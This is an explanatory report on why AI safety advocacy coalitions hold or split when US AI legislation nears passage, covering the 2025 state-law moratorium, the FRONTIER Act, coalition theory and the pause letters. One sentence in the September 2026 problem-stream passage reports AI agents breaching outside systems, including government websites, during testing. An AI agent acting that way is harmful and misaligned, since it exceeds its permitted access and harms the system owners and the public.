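# How AI Safety Advocacy Coalitions Hold or Break When Laws Can Be Passed

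## Advocacy coalitions, policy windows and the groups involved

Organisations that want laws against catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), such as mass-casualty misuse or a loss of human control over AI systems, have rarely been strong enough to pass one alone. Since 2023 they have worked with labour unions, civil-rights and consumer groups, children's advocates, academics, conservatives and, on some bills, AI companies. *The advocacy coalition framework*, by the political scientists Weible and Nohrstedt, defines an advocacy coalition as actors who share "policy core beliefs", their basic positions on one policy field, and who coordinate what they do. Many alliances around AI meet only the second condition, because their members coordinate but disagree about whose harm matters most. This disagreement causes them little trouble until a legislature is about to act.

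In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* lists objections from 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and 140 civil-society organisations. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, Axios (2025) reported.

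A year later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, and it would displace state laws on the same catastrophic risks. This time the groups' responses differed. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Trahan's office, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that began as a student campaign, calling the bill "very much a step in the right direction". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which like Encode had campaigned against the 2025 ban, welcomed some changes in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. But it objected that the bill would displace state laws immediately, while the federal audit system would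 take years to build. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed an earlier draft but now backed the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, also from Trahan's office.

### Blocking, enacting and preemption

Part of the difference is that a blocking coalition needs to agree only that a proposal should fail. In 2025 the Heritage Foundation worried about the constitutional role of state legislatures, while the Leadership Conference worried about patients with no redress after an automated system denies them care. Neither had to accept the other's reason or settle what states should do with the power they kept. That July, a group of rights and consumer organisations told the White House, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". This position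 suits a blocking coalition because it leaves nothing to bargain over.

An enacting coalition has to agree on which harms a law covers, who enforces it and what to give up for votes, and then pass it. In Washington, the concession has usually been to accept preemption, which means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, while a federal ceiling prevents stricter state laws.

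Supporters of preemption want a single set of rules nationwide. In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition led by the free-market group Americans for Prosperity asked Congress for a temporary ban on certain state AI laws, arguing that fragmented regulation threatens national security. In June, more than 130 unions, rights groups and children's organisations opposed to preemption replied in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the few state laws to have passed deliberately match one another, and asked for "a strong federal floor". They were objecting to Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, which would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying the draft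 would turn a floor into a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but has no expiry date.

### Policy windows

The periods when members of a blocking coalition try to pass laws are short. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the usual account of these periods in 1984. He built on an earlier "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises that model as one in which problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon reduced these to three streams. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds the proposals that people inside and outside government have worked out, and the politics stream holds the political conditions that affect what lawmakers will take up, such as public mood or an approaching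 election. A policy window is the brief period in which someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who invest time and money in doing so policy entrepreneurs.

Advocates need a workable proposal ready before a problem gets attention, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone has designed a solution to the first. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) add that most policy windows close before anyone can use them.

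In September 2026, Washington's problem stream included several AI safety concerns. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists new disclosures that AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. It also lists the resignation of a researcher from the AI company Anthropic whose warning of existential risk went viral. Proposals for legislation included the FRONTIER Act and a Senate draft. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would put a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. But political conditions were unfavorable. President Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" early in the month, and Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two safety bills. By 29 September, it was unclear whether senators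 could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same day, Trump and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

Kingdon's framework does not settle whether a window closed that month or never quite opened, and its vagueness is a known weakness. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, cites a review of more than 300 articles which found that scholars use Kingdon's terms but define them differently. It also points out that he designed the framework to explain how issues reach the agenda. Later scholars extended it to the decision itself, the stage that matters most for alliances.

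Once there is a bill, allies who have asked together for "safety" or "accountability" must take a position on specific wording. The June 2026 draft offered a compromise that barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models but left them free to regulate how people use and deploy them. The groups that signed the Demand Progress letter thought this compromise would fail in practice, because the way to stop a model from helping with a bioweapon or producing child sexual abuse material is to train it not to, and training is part of development. Allies who share every aim can still end up on different sides if some think the wording is workable and others think it is a trap.

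Groups also have to decide quickly. In 2025 Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a softer version of the state-law ban, and groups had to judge the new text almost overnight. Blackburn abandoned it shortly before the vote. Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to get from discussion draft to introduced bill. A small policy organisation can read and answer a redraft in that time, but a union or a federation of parents' groups will find this harder because it has affiliates to consult.

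A single draft can help some groups in a coalition and hurt others. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a group worried mainly about catastrophe could see rules it liked spread nationwide. The same draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, a loss for writers and musicians who want to know whether companies used their work. Offers can also be narrower. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower advocates refused to accept preemption in exchange for federal whistleblower protections, in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

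### Who takes part

AI safety groups put catastrophic or existential risk first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research organisation. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and it also lobbies for binding rules. Encode and ARI work mostly on legislation and address children's safety and consumer harm as well as catastrophe, which makes them natural go-betweens. PauseAI, a protest movement, wants an international halt to the development of more powerful systems. It belongs to the radical flank, the part of a movement with the most far-reaching demands or tactics.

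Ethics and rights groups, such as the AI Now Institute, Access Now and the Leadership Conference, concentrate on harm that is already happening, including discrimination in hiring and medical care, surveillance, and decisions nobody can appeal. They have won most of their protections through state law, or hope to, and the same is largely true of unions. The Service Employees International Union and the Communications Workers of America want a say over automation and over software that manages workers. The screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America West have members whose voices, faces and scripts AI can imitate. In November 2025, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, assembled more than 250 organisations, including SAG-AFTRA, to oppose a ban on state AI laws in a defence spending bill.

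Child-safety groups range from Common Sense Media, a large national organisation, to small foundations run by bereaved parents. ParentsTogether Action is another regular signatory. These groups want limits on chatbots that sexualise children or encourage self-harm, and lawmakers of both parties find them hard to refuse.

Conservative groups disagree about whether states should be able to restrain large technology companies. The Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, distrust these companies and defend the right of states to restrain them. Americans for Prosperity is the leading advocate of overriding those states.

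AI companies have the least settled place in these coalitions, since the rules would bind them. Lau and colleagues record that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI then joined Anthropic in a pledge to do so. Such allies bring technical authority and money, but also suspicion. That same month, twenty organisations asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set the standards, in a letter published by ARI (2026).

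Free-market groups and trade associations usually oppose state rules, but not all of them oppose federal ones. TechNet, a network of technology executives, responded to the FRONTIER Act by saying that America needs a federal framework for evaluating national-security risks. It called the June draft, with its broader preemption, a constructive starting point.

### Judging whether an alliance held

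A four-point scale makes it possible to compare what these groups did when a decision was near.

| Outcome | What members did | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The main kinds of member took the same position on the same text | A joint letter, shared sponsorship of a bill, no public dissent |
| Narrowed | Some members went quiet or neutral; the rest went on acting together | Fewer or less varied signatories |
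| Ran in parallel | Groups pushed the same way without coordinating | Separate letters with separate demands |
| Split | Members took opposing sides, or some accepted a deal that others rejected | Endorsements and opposition to the same bill |

An alliance that held differs from groups that acted in parallel in how much its members coordinated, which outsiders can see only in part. Weible and Nohrstedt distinguish strong coordination, in which actors jointly make and carry out plans, from weak coordination, in which they exchange information or adjust their behaviour to a shared goal. On 16 June 2026, state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the Obernolte–Trahan draft in a letter hosted by ARI (2026). The Demand Progress letter followed two days later, which could be a division of labour or a coincidence. Judgements based on public documents will therefore tend to understate how much allies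 worked together.

A group's absence from a letter is even harder to interpret, because the group may have disagreed with the letter or may simply not have been asked to sign. The absence of Encode, ARI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund from the Demand Progress letter does not show that they supported the draft. ARI was running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to drop the preemption clause.

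The favourable comments on the FRONTIER Act should be read with the same care, because they come from a collection that one of its sponsors put together. Even there, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. ARI's main complaint was nearly identical, yet the institute looks like a supporter and ARI looks like a critic. When statements are this conditional, a group's actions once a vote is due are better evidence of its position than its first press release.

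Joint letters are the best of these signs, and comparing the names on them is more informative than counting them. Eight of the twenty organisations on the September 2026 letter had also signed the one in June, but the unions had dropped out and the main safety groups had joined. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed a statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", which is the safety groups' language. But the letter set out minimum demands without endorsing a bill, and signing such a letter commits a group to little.

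A coalition's stability is a poor guide to its success. Members may stay together because they ask for little or never face a choice that would divide them, and a coalition can lose half its members and still get its law. Success here means only that the coalition got what it asked for. The groups that defeated the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws kept states free to legislate, but whether that made anyone safer depends on what the states then passed.

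Risk reduction is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can count the catastrophes a law averted. The evidence has to be indirect, such as whether the duties are binding, whether somebody outside the company checks compliance, and who can stop a dangerous release. Carson raised the last point about the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt deployment but would leave the first decision to release a high-risk model to the developer, based on its own weighing of costs and benefits.

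## What political science says about why coalitions hold or break

In the 1980s the American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith set out to explain how policy changes over a decade or more. Their advocacy coalition framework starts from the "policy subsystem", meaning everyone who tries to influence policy on one subject in one territory, including officials, companies, campaigners, scientists and journalists. People in a subsystem cannot study every question afresh, so they rely on what they already believe. They look for allies with similar beliefs and try to get those beliefs into law before their opponents can enact their own.

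### Beliefs and bargaining

The framework sorts beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person applies to every subject, such as how far to trust markets or the state. Policy core beliefs come next, followed by secondary beliefs, which concern details such as thresholds and penalties. Someone whose deep core beliefs include a distrust of concentrated private power might therefore hold the policy core belief that government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. The same person's view of how much training compute a model must use before government can step in would be a secondary belief.

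Weible and Nohrstedt list the hypotheses that follow from this hierarchy. When policy core beliefs are in dispute, the line-up of allies and opponents should stay "rather stable" for about a decade. Allies should agree on the policy core and disagree more on secondary matters. Under pressure, a group should give up secondary beliefs before it admits any weakness in its policy core.

A coalition should therefore survive a dispute over fines more easily than one over whose harm matters most. But these disputes are hard to tell apart in advance. A rights group that won its protections in state legislatures may treat state authority as a principle, while a safety group may care little which government writes a rule as long as one does. Accepting a clause that preempts state law would then be a compromise of principle only for the rights group. Labeling a belief "secondary" only after a group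 concedes it makes the hypothesis impossible to refute.

Another hypothesis is that leaders have less freedom to choose their positions in purposive groups, which people join for a cause, than in material groups, which people join for economic benefit. A trade association can change its argument as long as its members still benefit, but supporters of a cause may leave a leader who compromises on it. If this is right, AI safety groups, rights groups and bereaved parents' foundations should find bargaining hard. AI companies should find it easier, and so should unions when the subject is jobs or pay.

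Sabatier and his colleagues also described a "devil shift", in which people in a policy fight exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are. They combined this with a finding from psychology that people remember losses more than gains. Weible and Nohrstedt treat the devil shift as one reason coalitions act at all, since members who overestimate a threat also overestimate the harm of doing nothing. The effect is probably less helpful once a bill is under consideration, because a group that sees its opponents this way will suspect any text those opponents are willing to accept, and may come to suspect an ally who accepts it too.

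### Tests of the framework

*Explaining Change in Policy Subsystems* (Jenkins-Smith, St. Clair and Woods, 1991) examined the ten-year stability hypothesis by tracking coalition membership and defection over time in American offshore oil policy. Weible and Nohrstedt cite it as one of six studies with mixed results overall, in which some members stayed and others defected. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, a review of research on alliances between campaign groups, conclude from it that American lobbying coalitions must constantly adapt to elections, resources and shifts in the political climate. On that reading, coalitions are much less stable than the hypothesis suggests.

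Tests of the belief hierarchy have also had mixed results. The framework predicts that opposing coalitions will learn from each other in their secondary beliefs, but Weible and Nohrstedt report that Larsen and colleagues (2006) found such learning in policy core beliefs as well. If policy core beliefs can change, a group might switch sides because it was persuaded, and an observer who assumes those beliefs are fixed would mistake the switch for a bargain.

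The framework's founders intended it as a causal theory, and Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier's *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework* considers what six case studies imply for it. In a later review, Keith Dowding calls the framework largely descriptive and argues that most of its hypotheses are "relatively trivial" and that researchers have confirmed few of them. The charge of triviality is somewhat fair for the claim that allies agree on important things more than on details, but less so for the ten-year claim, which is specific enough to be wrong and which the offshore oil evidence partly contradicts.

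Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had long-established policy fields in mind, but AI policy is new. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues use the term "nascent subsystem" for a newly arrived issue, such as a disruptive technology, on which political actors are only starting to work out what they think. Researchers don't yet know whether core beliefs outrank secondary ones in such a setting. *New issues on the agenda*, by Ingold, Wiget and colleagues, examines that question using four recent issues, including fracking and pesticide risks. Olofsson argues in *Rapid Subsystem Emergence* that coalitions sometimes develop quickly because a policy change is imminent, which reverses the usual order of events. Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt note in *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change* that what makes coalitions change later is poorly understood.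 Most current AI alliances date from 2023 or later, so researchers can't yet test the ten-year hypothesis on them. They can already test a weaker version, which predicts that groups with different policy cores will drift back to separate sides once they face a real choice.

### Free riding, threats and trust

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest is not enough to make people act together. A law that prevented an AI catastrophe would protect everyone, including organisations that spent nothing on passing it, so each organisation has a reason to leave the work to the others. Olson expected large groups to fail for this reason unless contributors received some private benefit or a few members cared enough to do the work themselves. Free riding would weaken a coalition quietly, as members kept their logos on joint letters but put their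 staff and money into other work. It does not explain a public split, because a free rider still wants the bill to pass.

Coalitions form despite the free-rider problem Olson described, partly because like-minded people have less to negotiate and so find it easier to work together. The prospect of winning also helps. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they see bipartisanship as a sign that it will succeed.

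In a review of research on how alliances between movements begin and end, Van Dyke and Amos identify five influences on whether one forms: social ties, the way each organisation works, ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources. Threats are among the most powerful of the political influences. In Cleveland, for example, efforts to close abortion clinics united local chapters of the National Organization for Women that had been divided by class. An alliance can also end when its members think the threat has passed. A coalition against the Iraq war dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its Democratic members had seen Republican leadership as the problem. An alliance formed in response to a hostile bill may likewise struggle to last once the fight over the bill is over.

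Shared ideology matters more when coalition members work closely together. Van Dyke and Amos describe Haydu's research on the American clean food movement of the late nineteenth century, which concluded that members' separate reasons for joining made a broad coalition easier to build. Western farmers feared Eastern big business, temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drink, and a consumers' league saw women as protectors of the household. But groups that attend the same meetings and plan joint actions need more in common. Van Dyke and Amos cite a formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands whose disputes over strategy and message made it harder to mobilise people. A coalition trying to block a law can work even if its members have separate reasons for opposing it, but one trying to pass a law needs closer cooperation.

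A change in the law can also break up a coalition over a disagreement its members used to tolerate. In the early 1970s, Feminists for Life worked with mainstream feminist organisations on the Equal Rights Amendment and on violence against women. After the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision made abortion a central feminist issue, it had increasing trouble finding partners. Its opposition to abortion had not prevented cooperation when abortion was less central. Preemption could similarly divide groups that agree about AI's dangers.

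Personal trust and money also affect whether coalitions survive. Van Dyke and Amos emphasise "bridge builders", people with ties to several organisations, who in one study helped environmental, labour and peace groups overcome class differences. Staff and communications provided by unions sustained a Wisconsin alliance of unions and environmentalists for ten years. It collapsed after those resources declined and members' ideological differences and communication failures weakened it. But a poorer group can end up changing its public demands to suit a richer partner. The Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main demand, indigenous rights and autonomy, to win the support of international organisations such as Greenpeace.

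Shared ideology may also affect the terms strangers offer each other when they form partnerships. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) reports research by Laroze and colleagues in which people offered better terms to coalition partners who shared their beliefs. Much of this literature consists of case studies of protest movements, which are a loose guide to professional lobbying. Van Dyke and Amos add that research on what makes coalitions succeed, rather than what makes them form, remains limited.

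### When a diverse coalition wins

Some of the best evidence on coalition success comes from *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019), which studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured how far each attained its policy preferences. A diverse coalition, such as one between a business association and a charity, shows policymakers that different interests agree on something. But it is also harder to run, and its members risk their reputations with their own supporters. Junk expected the benefit to outweigh these drawbacks only on salient issues, and the results supported this. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success on salient issues, but less success on issues of low salience.

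"Salient" here means that many lobbyists are active on the issue, which is related to public attention but distinct from it. A dispute over AI liability could attract many lobbyists even if most voters have never heard of it. Junk suggests that the pattern arises because policymakers worry more about a political backlash when many organisations are watching, and because members of a diverse coalition have more reason to overcome their differences when they face competition. The study is observational, so it cannot rule out that diverse groups gather around causes that were going to win anyway.

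American evidence is similar. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examines which organisations representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor co-signed public comments on proposed federal rules between 2004 and 2014. Their influence on behalf of people facing several disadvantages at once was associated with particular features of their coalitions, including the diversity of the member organisations, but not with working in a coalition by itself.

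A coalition that wants to win on a contested AI bill thus has good reason to recruit partners who differ from one another, but such partners are also the most likely to disagree about the final text.

### Radical flanks

A movement's radical flank might discredit its moderates by association, or make them look reasonable by comparison.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about an activist group whose aims and tactics varied, then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants who read about these tactics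 gave the moderate group an average support score of 73.2, against 69.3 among those who read about peaceful marches and teach-ins. Their stated willingness to act for the moderate group averaged 53.1, against 48.9. The effect in the animal-rights experiment was also small and in the same direction. The radical group itself lost support because of both its tactics and its aims.

Radical aims did not change support for the moderates in either experiment. PauseAI's call for an international halt is a radical aim, so on this evidence the demand alone should do little to help or hurt groups that ask for audits and incident reports. Simpson and colleagues point out that their design made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about them in quick succession. The design also did not include opponents trying to link the moderates to the radicals, as a company fighting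 a bill might well do.

Later results are less consistent. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about protests. In a British experiment with 485 people, about cuts to sustainable catering at a university, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455 people, about fracking, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

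Evidence from real protests suggests the effect is small or short-lived. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. It compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with coverage of the more moderate Fridays for Future. When Last Generation had been in the news more over the previous 30 days, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than the moderate group's own coverage would have predicted. Comments at left-leaning outlets also became more favourable, but those at right-leaning outlets became less so. The benefits did not appear over longer periods. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the British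 group's disruptions did not turn the public or policymakers against net-zero policies, though the group's effect on support for the climate movement was more ambiguous.

The partisan split in the German comments is a warning to any AI coalition that needs conservatives. But these studies examined the public and the press, not whether a moderate group's allies stay or leave when radicals become prominent.

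### Research on AI policy itself

Few researchers have applied any of this to AI. In a master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation*, Lake (2026) used the framework's categories to compare submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation with the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024. Beliefs formed clusters that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Beliefs that groups had expressed as workable rules, for example about oversight or administrative responsibility, were more visible in the Act than broad ethical claims. If this holds elsewhere, the drafting of a law will disappoint some members of an alliance more than others, even when nobody betrays them. Lake used the framework to classify beliefs and declined to treat it as a causal account of influence.

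A conference paper by Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author identifies two coalitions in American AI policy under President Biden, one favouring minimal regulation and the other stricter controls, and concludes that the coalition favouring minimal regulation had more influence. Another, *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025), traces coalitions in Chinese news coverage from 2013 to 2023. It finds that the dominant coalition changed its policy core from upgrading domestic industry to leading global AI governance in competition with the United States. That is quick for a belief that should be hard to change, although central and local governments had become more involved in the meantime.

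Two earlier papers used other theories. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treated AI researchers partly as a network of experts, whose influence depends on cohesion, credibility, access to officials, and getting involved while policymaking is still at an early stage or technocratic. It expected researchers to keep their access, but warned that AI might become tied to broader political beliefs. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed that people concerned with near-term and long-term AI harms could seek an "incompletely theorised agreement", supporting the same policy for different reasons. The clean food movement shows that such agreements can work. But the paper made this proposal before anyone had to choose between federal safety rules and state laws, and it is harder to set aside different reasons when they determine which legal text each side can accept.

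This evidence is limited to one thesis, two conference papers and two essays about what might happen. None was written to explain why members leave an AI alliance when a law is close to passing.

### A model with two issues

A small calculation shows how allies can split without free riding, misunderstanding or bad faith. Suppose an offer from Congress changes frontier safety rules by an amount *s* and the authority of states to regulate AI by an amount *r*. Positive numbers are improvements on the present situation and negative numbers are losses. A group's gain is

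gain = *a* × *s* + *b* × *r*

where *a* is the weight it gives to safety rules and *b* the weight it gives to state authority. It supports offers with a positive gain and opposes those with a negative one. The weights and offers here are invented, and they illustrate the logic without measuring any real group. The safety group has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. The labour or child-safety group has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.

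| Offer | *s* | *r* | Safety group's gain | Labour or child-safety group's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state laws, no safety rules | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 | Both oppose |
| Safety rules traded for preemption | 3 | −2 | +2 | −1.4 | They split |
| Safety rules with a federal floor | 3 | 0 | +3 | +0.6 | Both support |

The ban resembles the state-law moratorium of 2025, and the trade resembles the federal bills of 2026. Neither group's values change between rows, yet an alliance that was united against the ban can split over the trade.

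A small offer can also split these groups. If states lose authority worth 2, the safety group accepts any offer with *s* above 1, but the labour group holds out until *s* exceeds 10, so any offer between those values divides them. In general, a group accepts a loss of state authority of size *p* once *s* is greater than (*b*/*a*) × *p*, where *b*/*a* is 0.5 for the safety group and 5 for the labour group. A sponsor who wants both groups' support can restore some state authority or add a side payment worth more than 1.4 to the labour group, such as protection for workers or children.

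The safety group also has to guess what will happen if it refuses the trade. If refusing leads to either the federal floor, worth 3, or nothing, it is better than accepting the trade, worth 2, only when the chance of getting the floor is above two-thirds. If refusing leads to either the floor or the ban, worth −1, that chance has to be above three-quarters. The threat of a ban unites these groups when the ban is the only proposal, but once a trade is on offer, it makes the safety group more willing to accept a deal its ally rejects.

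Safety groups can split from each other in the same way. A group with identical weights might expect weak enforcement and so value the new rules at 0.5 instead of 3. It would then lose 0.5 from the trade and oppose a bill that its closest ally supports.

The calculation leaves out loyalty. A group that expects to need its partners next year might value their goodwill at more than 2 and turn the trade down. The calculation also assumes that a group will trade away any position for a large enough gain. That assumption is false under the advocacy coalition framework, where no value of *s* would be enough for a group that holds state authority as a policy core belief.

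The model and the hypothesis about purposive groups seem to conflict on the trade. The hypothesis implies that a safety group, because it exists for a cause, should be less willing to compromise than a union, but in the model the safety group takes the deal and the union refuses. The two are compatible if a group with a cause is rigid only about that cause and will give up other things for little in return. That would make it an unreliable partner for anyone who cares about those other things.

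### Predictions to test

1. Alliances hold more often against a bill than for one, and those that form against a threat weaken once it has passed.
2. Splits follow offers that improve one issue at the expense of another. Members divide according to the issue they value most, so a split in which groups with the same priorities scatter at random would count against the model.
3. Concessions on thresholds, penalties or agencies cost a coalition few members. Concessions on who may regulate, or on whose harm the law covers, cost it many.
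4. Groups with a cause refuse to bargain over that cause but trade other matters readily, while companies and unions move when a text changes what their members stand to gain or lose.
5. Alliances with bridge builders and a history of joint work lose fewer members under pressure than alliances that meet only on a letter.
6. Diverse coalitions get what they ask for more often when many lobbies are active on an issue, and less often when few are.
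7. Radical demands alone do little to moderates' public support. Disruptive or violent tactics may change it, but briefly and in different directions on the left and the right.

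## The open letters on pausing AI, 2023 to 2026

Signing a joint statement is the most basic form of cooperation between allies, and people worried about advanced AI have done it on a large scale three times. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

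| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat extinction risk as "a global priority" | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
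| Signatures | 31,810 | More than 350 at launch | More than 700 at launch, later 134,015 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

### The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories should use that time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. If companies did not quickly agree to pause, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also asked policymakers for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. Within days the institute had to explain, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it did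 not want to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market.

Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signers of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause on AI development, Fortune (2023) reported. Some other early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the institute then began verifying signatures, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. No leading laboratory paused. The people who could have ordered a pause did not sign, and many critics called the idea implausible, according to Time.

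The most damaging criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote, which supports the claim that AI poses "profound risks", begins by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter the same week. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. It asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

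The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They also objected to the institute behind the letter. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they call it "longtermist", a label for people who give great moral weight to the far future, and say they are dismayed that so many computing professionals signed. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* notes that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. It quotes Mitchell as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

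The two sides agreed on several details but disagreed about whose harm matters most, which is close to the reverse of what the advocacy coalition framework expects of allies. They might have supported the same watermarking bill, since people can support a bill for different reasons. But supporting the letter meant accepting its account of why a pause was needed, because much of its text was about "powerful digital minds" and the loss of control of civilisation.

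### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's statement left out nearly everything that people had been arguing about. It says only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and names no law, company or deadline. techyes reported that the organisers kept it short to make it as widely acceptable as possible. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes a preamble, which says that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might open up discussion.

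Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers of the statement on AI extinction. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks. The announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, also mentions executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta".

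The statement was meant to make it easier to talk about extinction without sounding eccentric, and it did. It is harder to connect to any decision. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, cited it in 2026 and complained that the Senate had still had "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, blames the pause letter for some of this. He declined to sign it but was at first glad it existed, a reaction he calls a mistake in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He argues that the letter weakened the extinction statement, because opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who raises catastrophic risk for supposedly wanting an immediate pause. The radical-flank experiments did not test this kind of attack,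 so they don't show whether he is right.

### The distraction argument

Some critics found the executives' signatures suspicious. An essay in Undark asks why the people building and profiting from AI were leading the call to focus on its existential risk. One possible reason it gives is that warning about a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than dealing with immediate harms.

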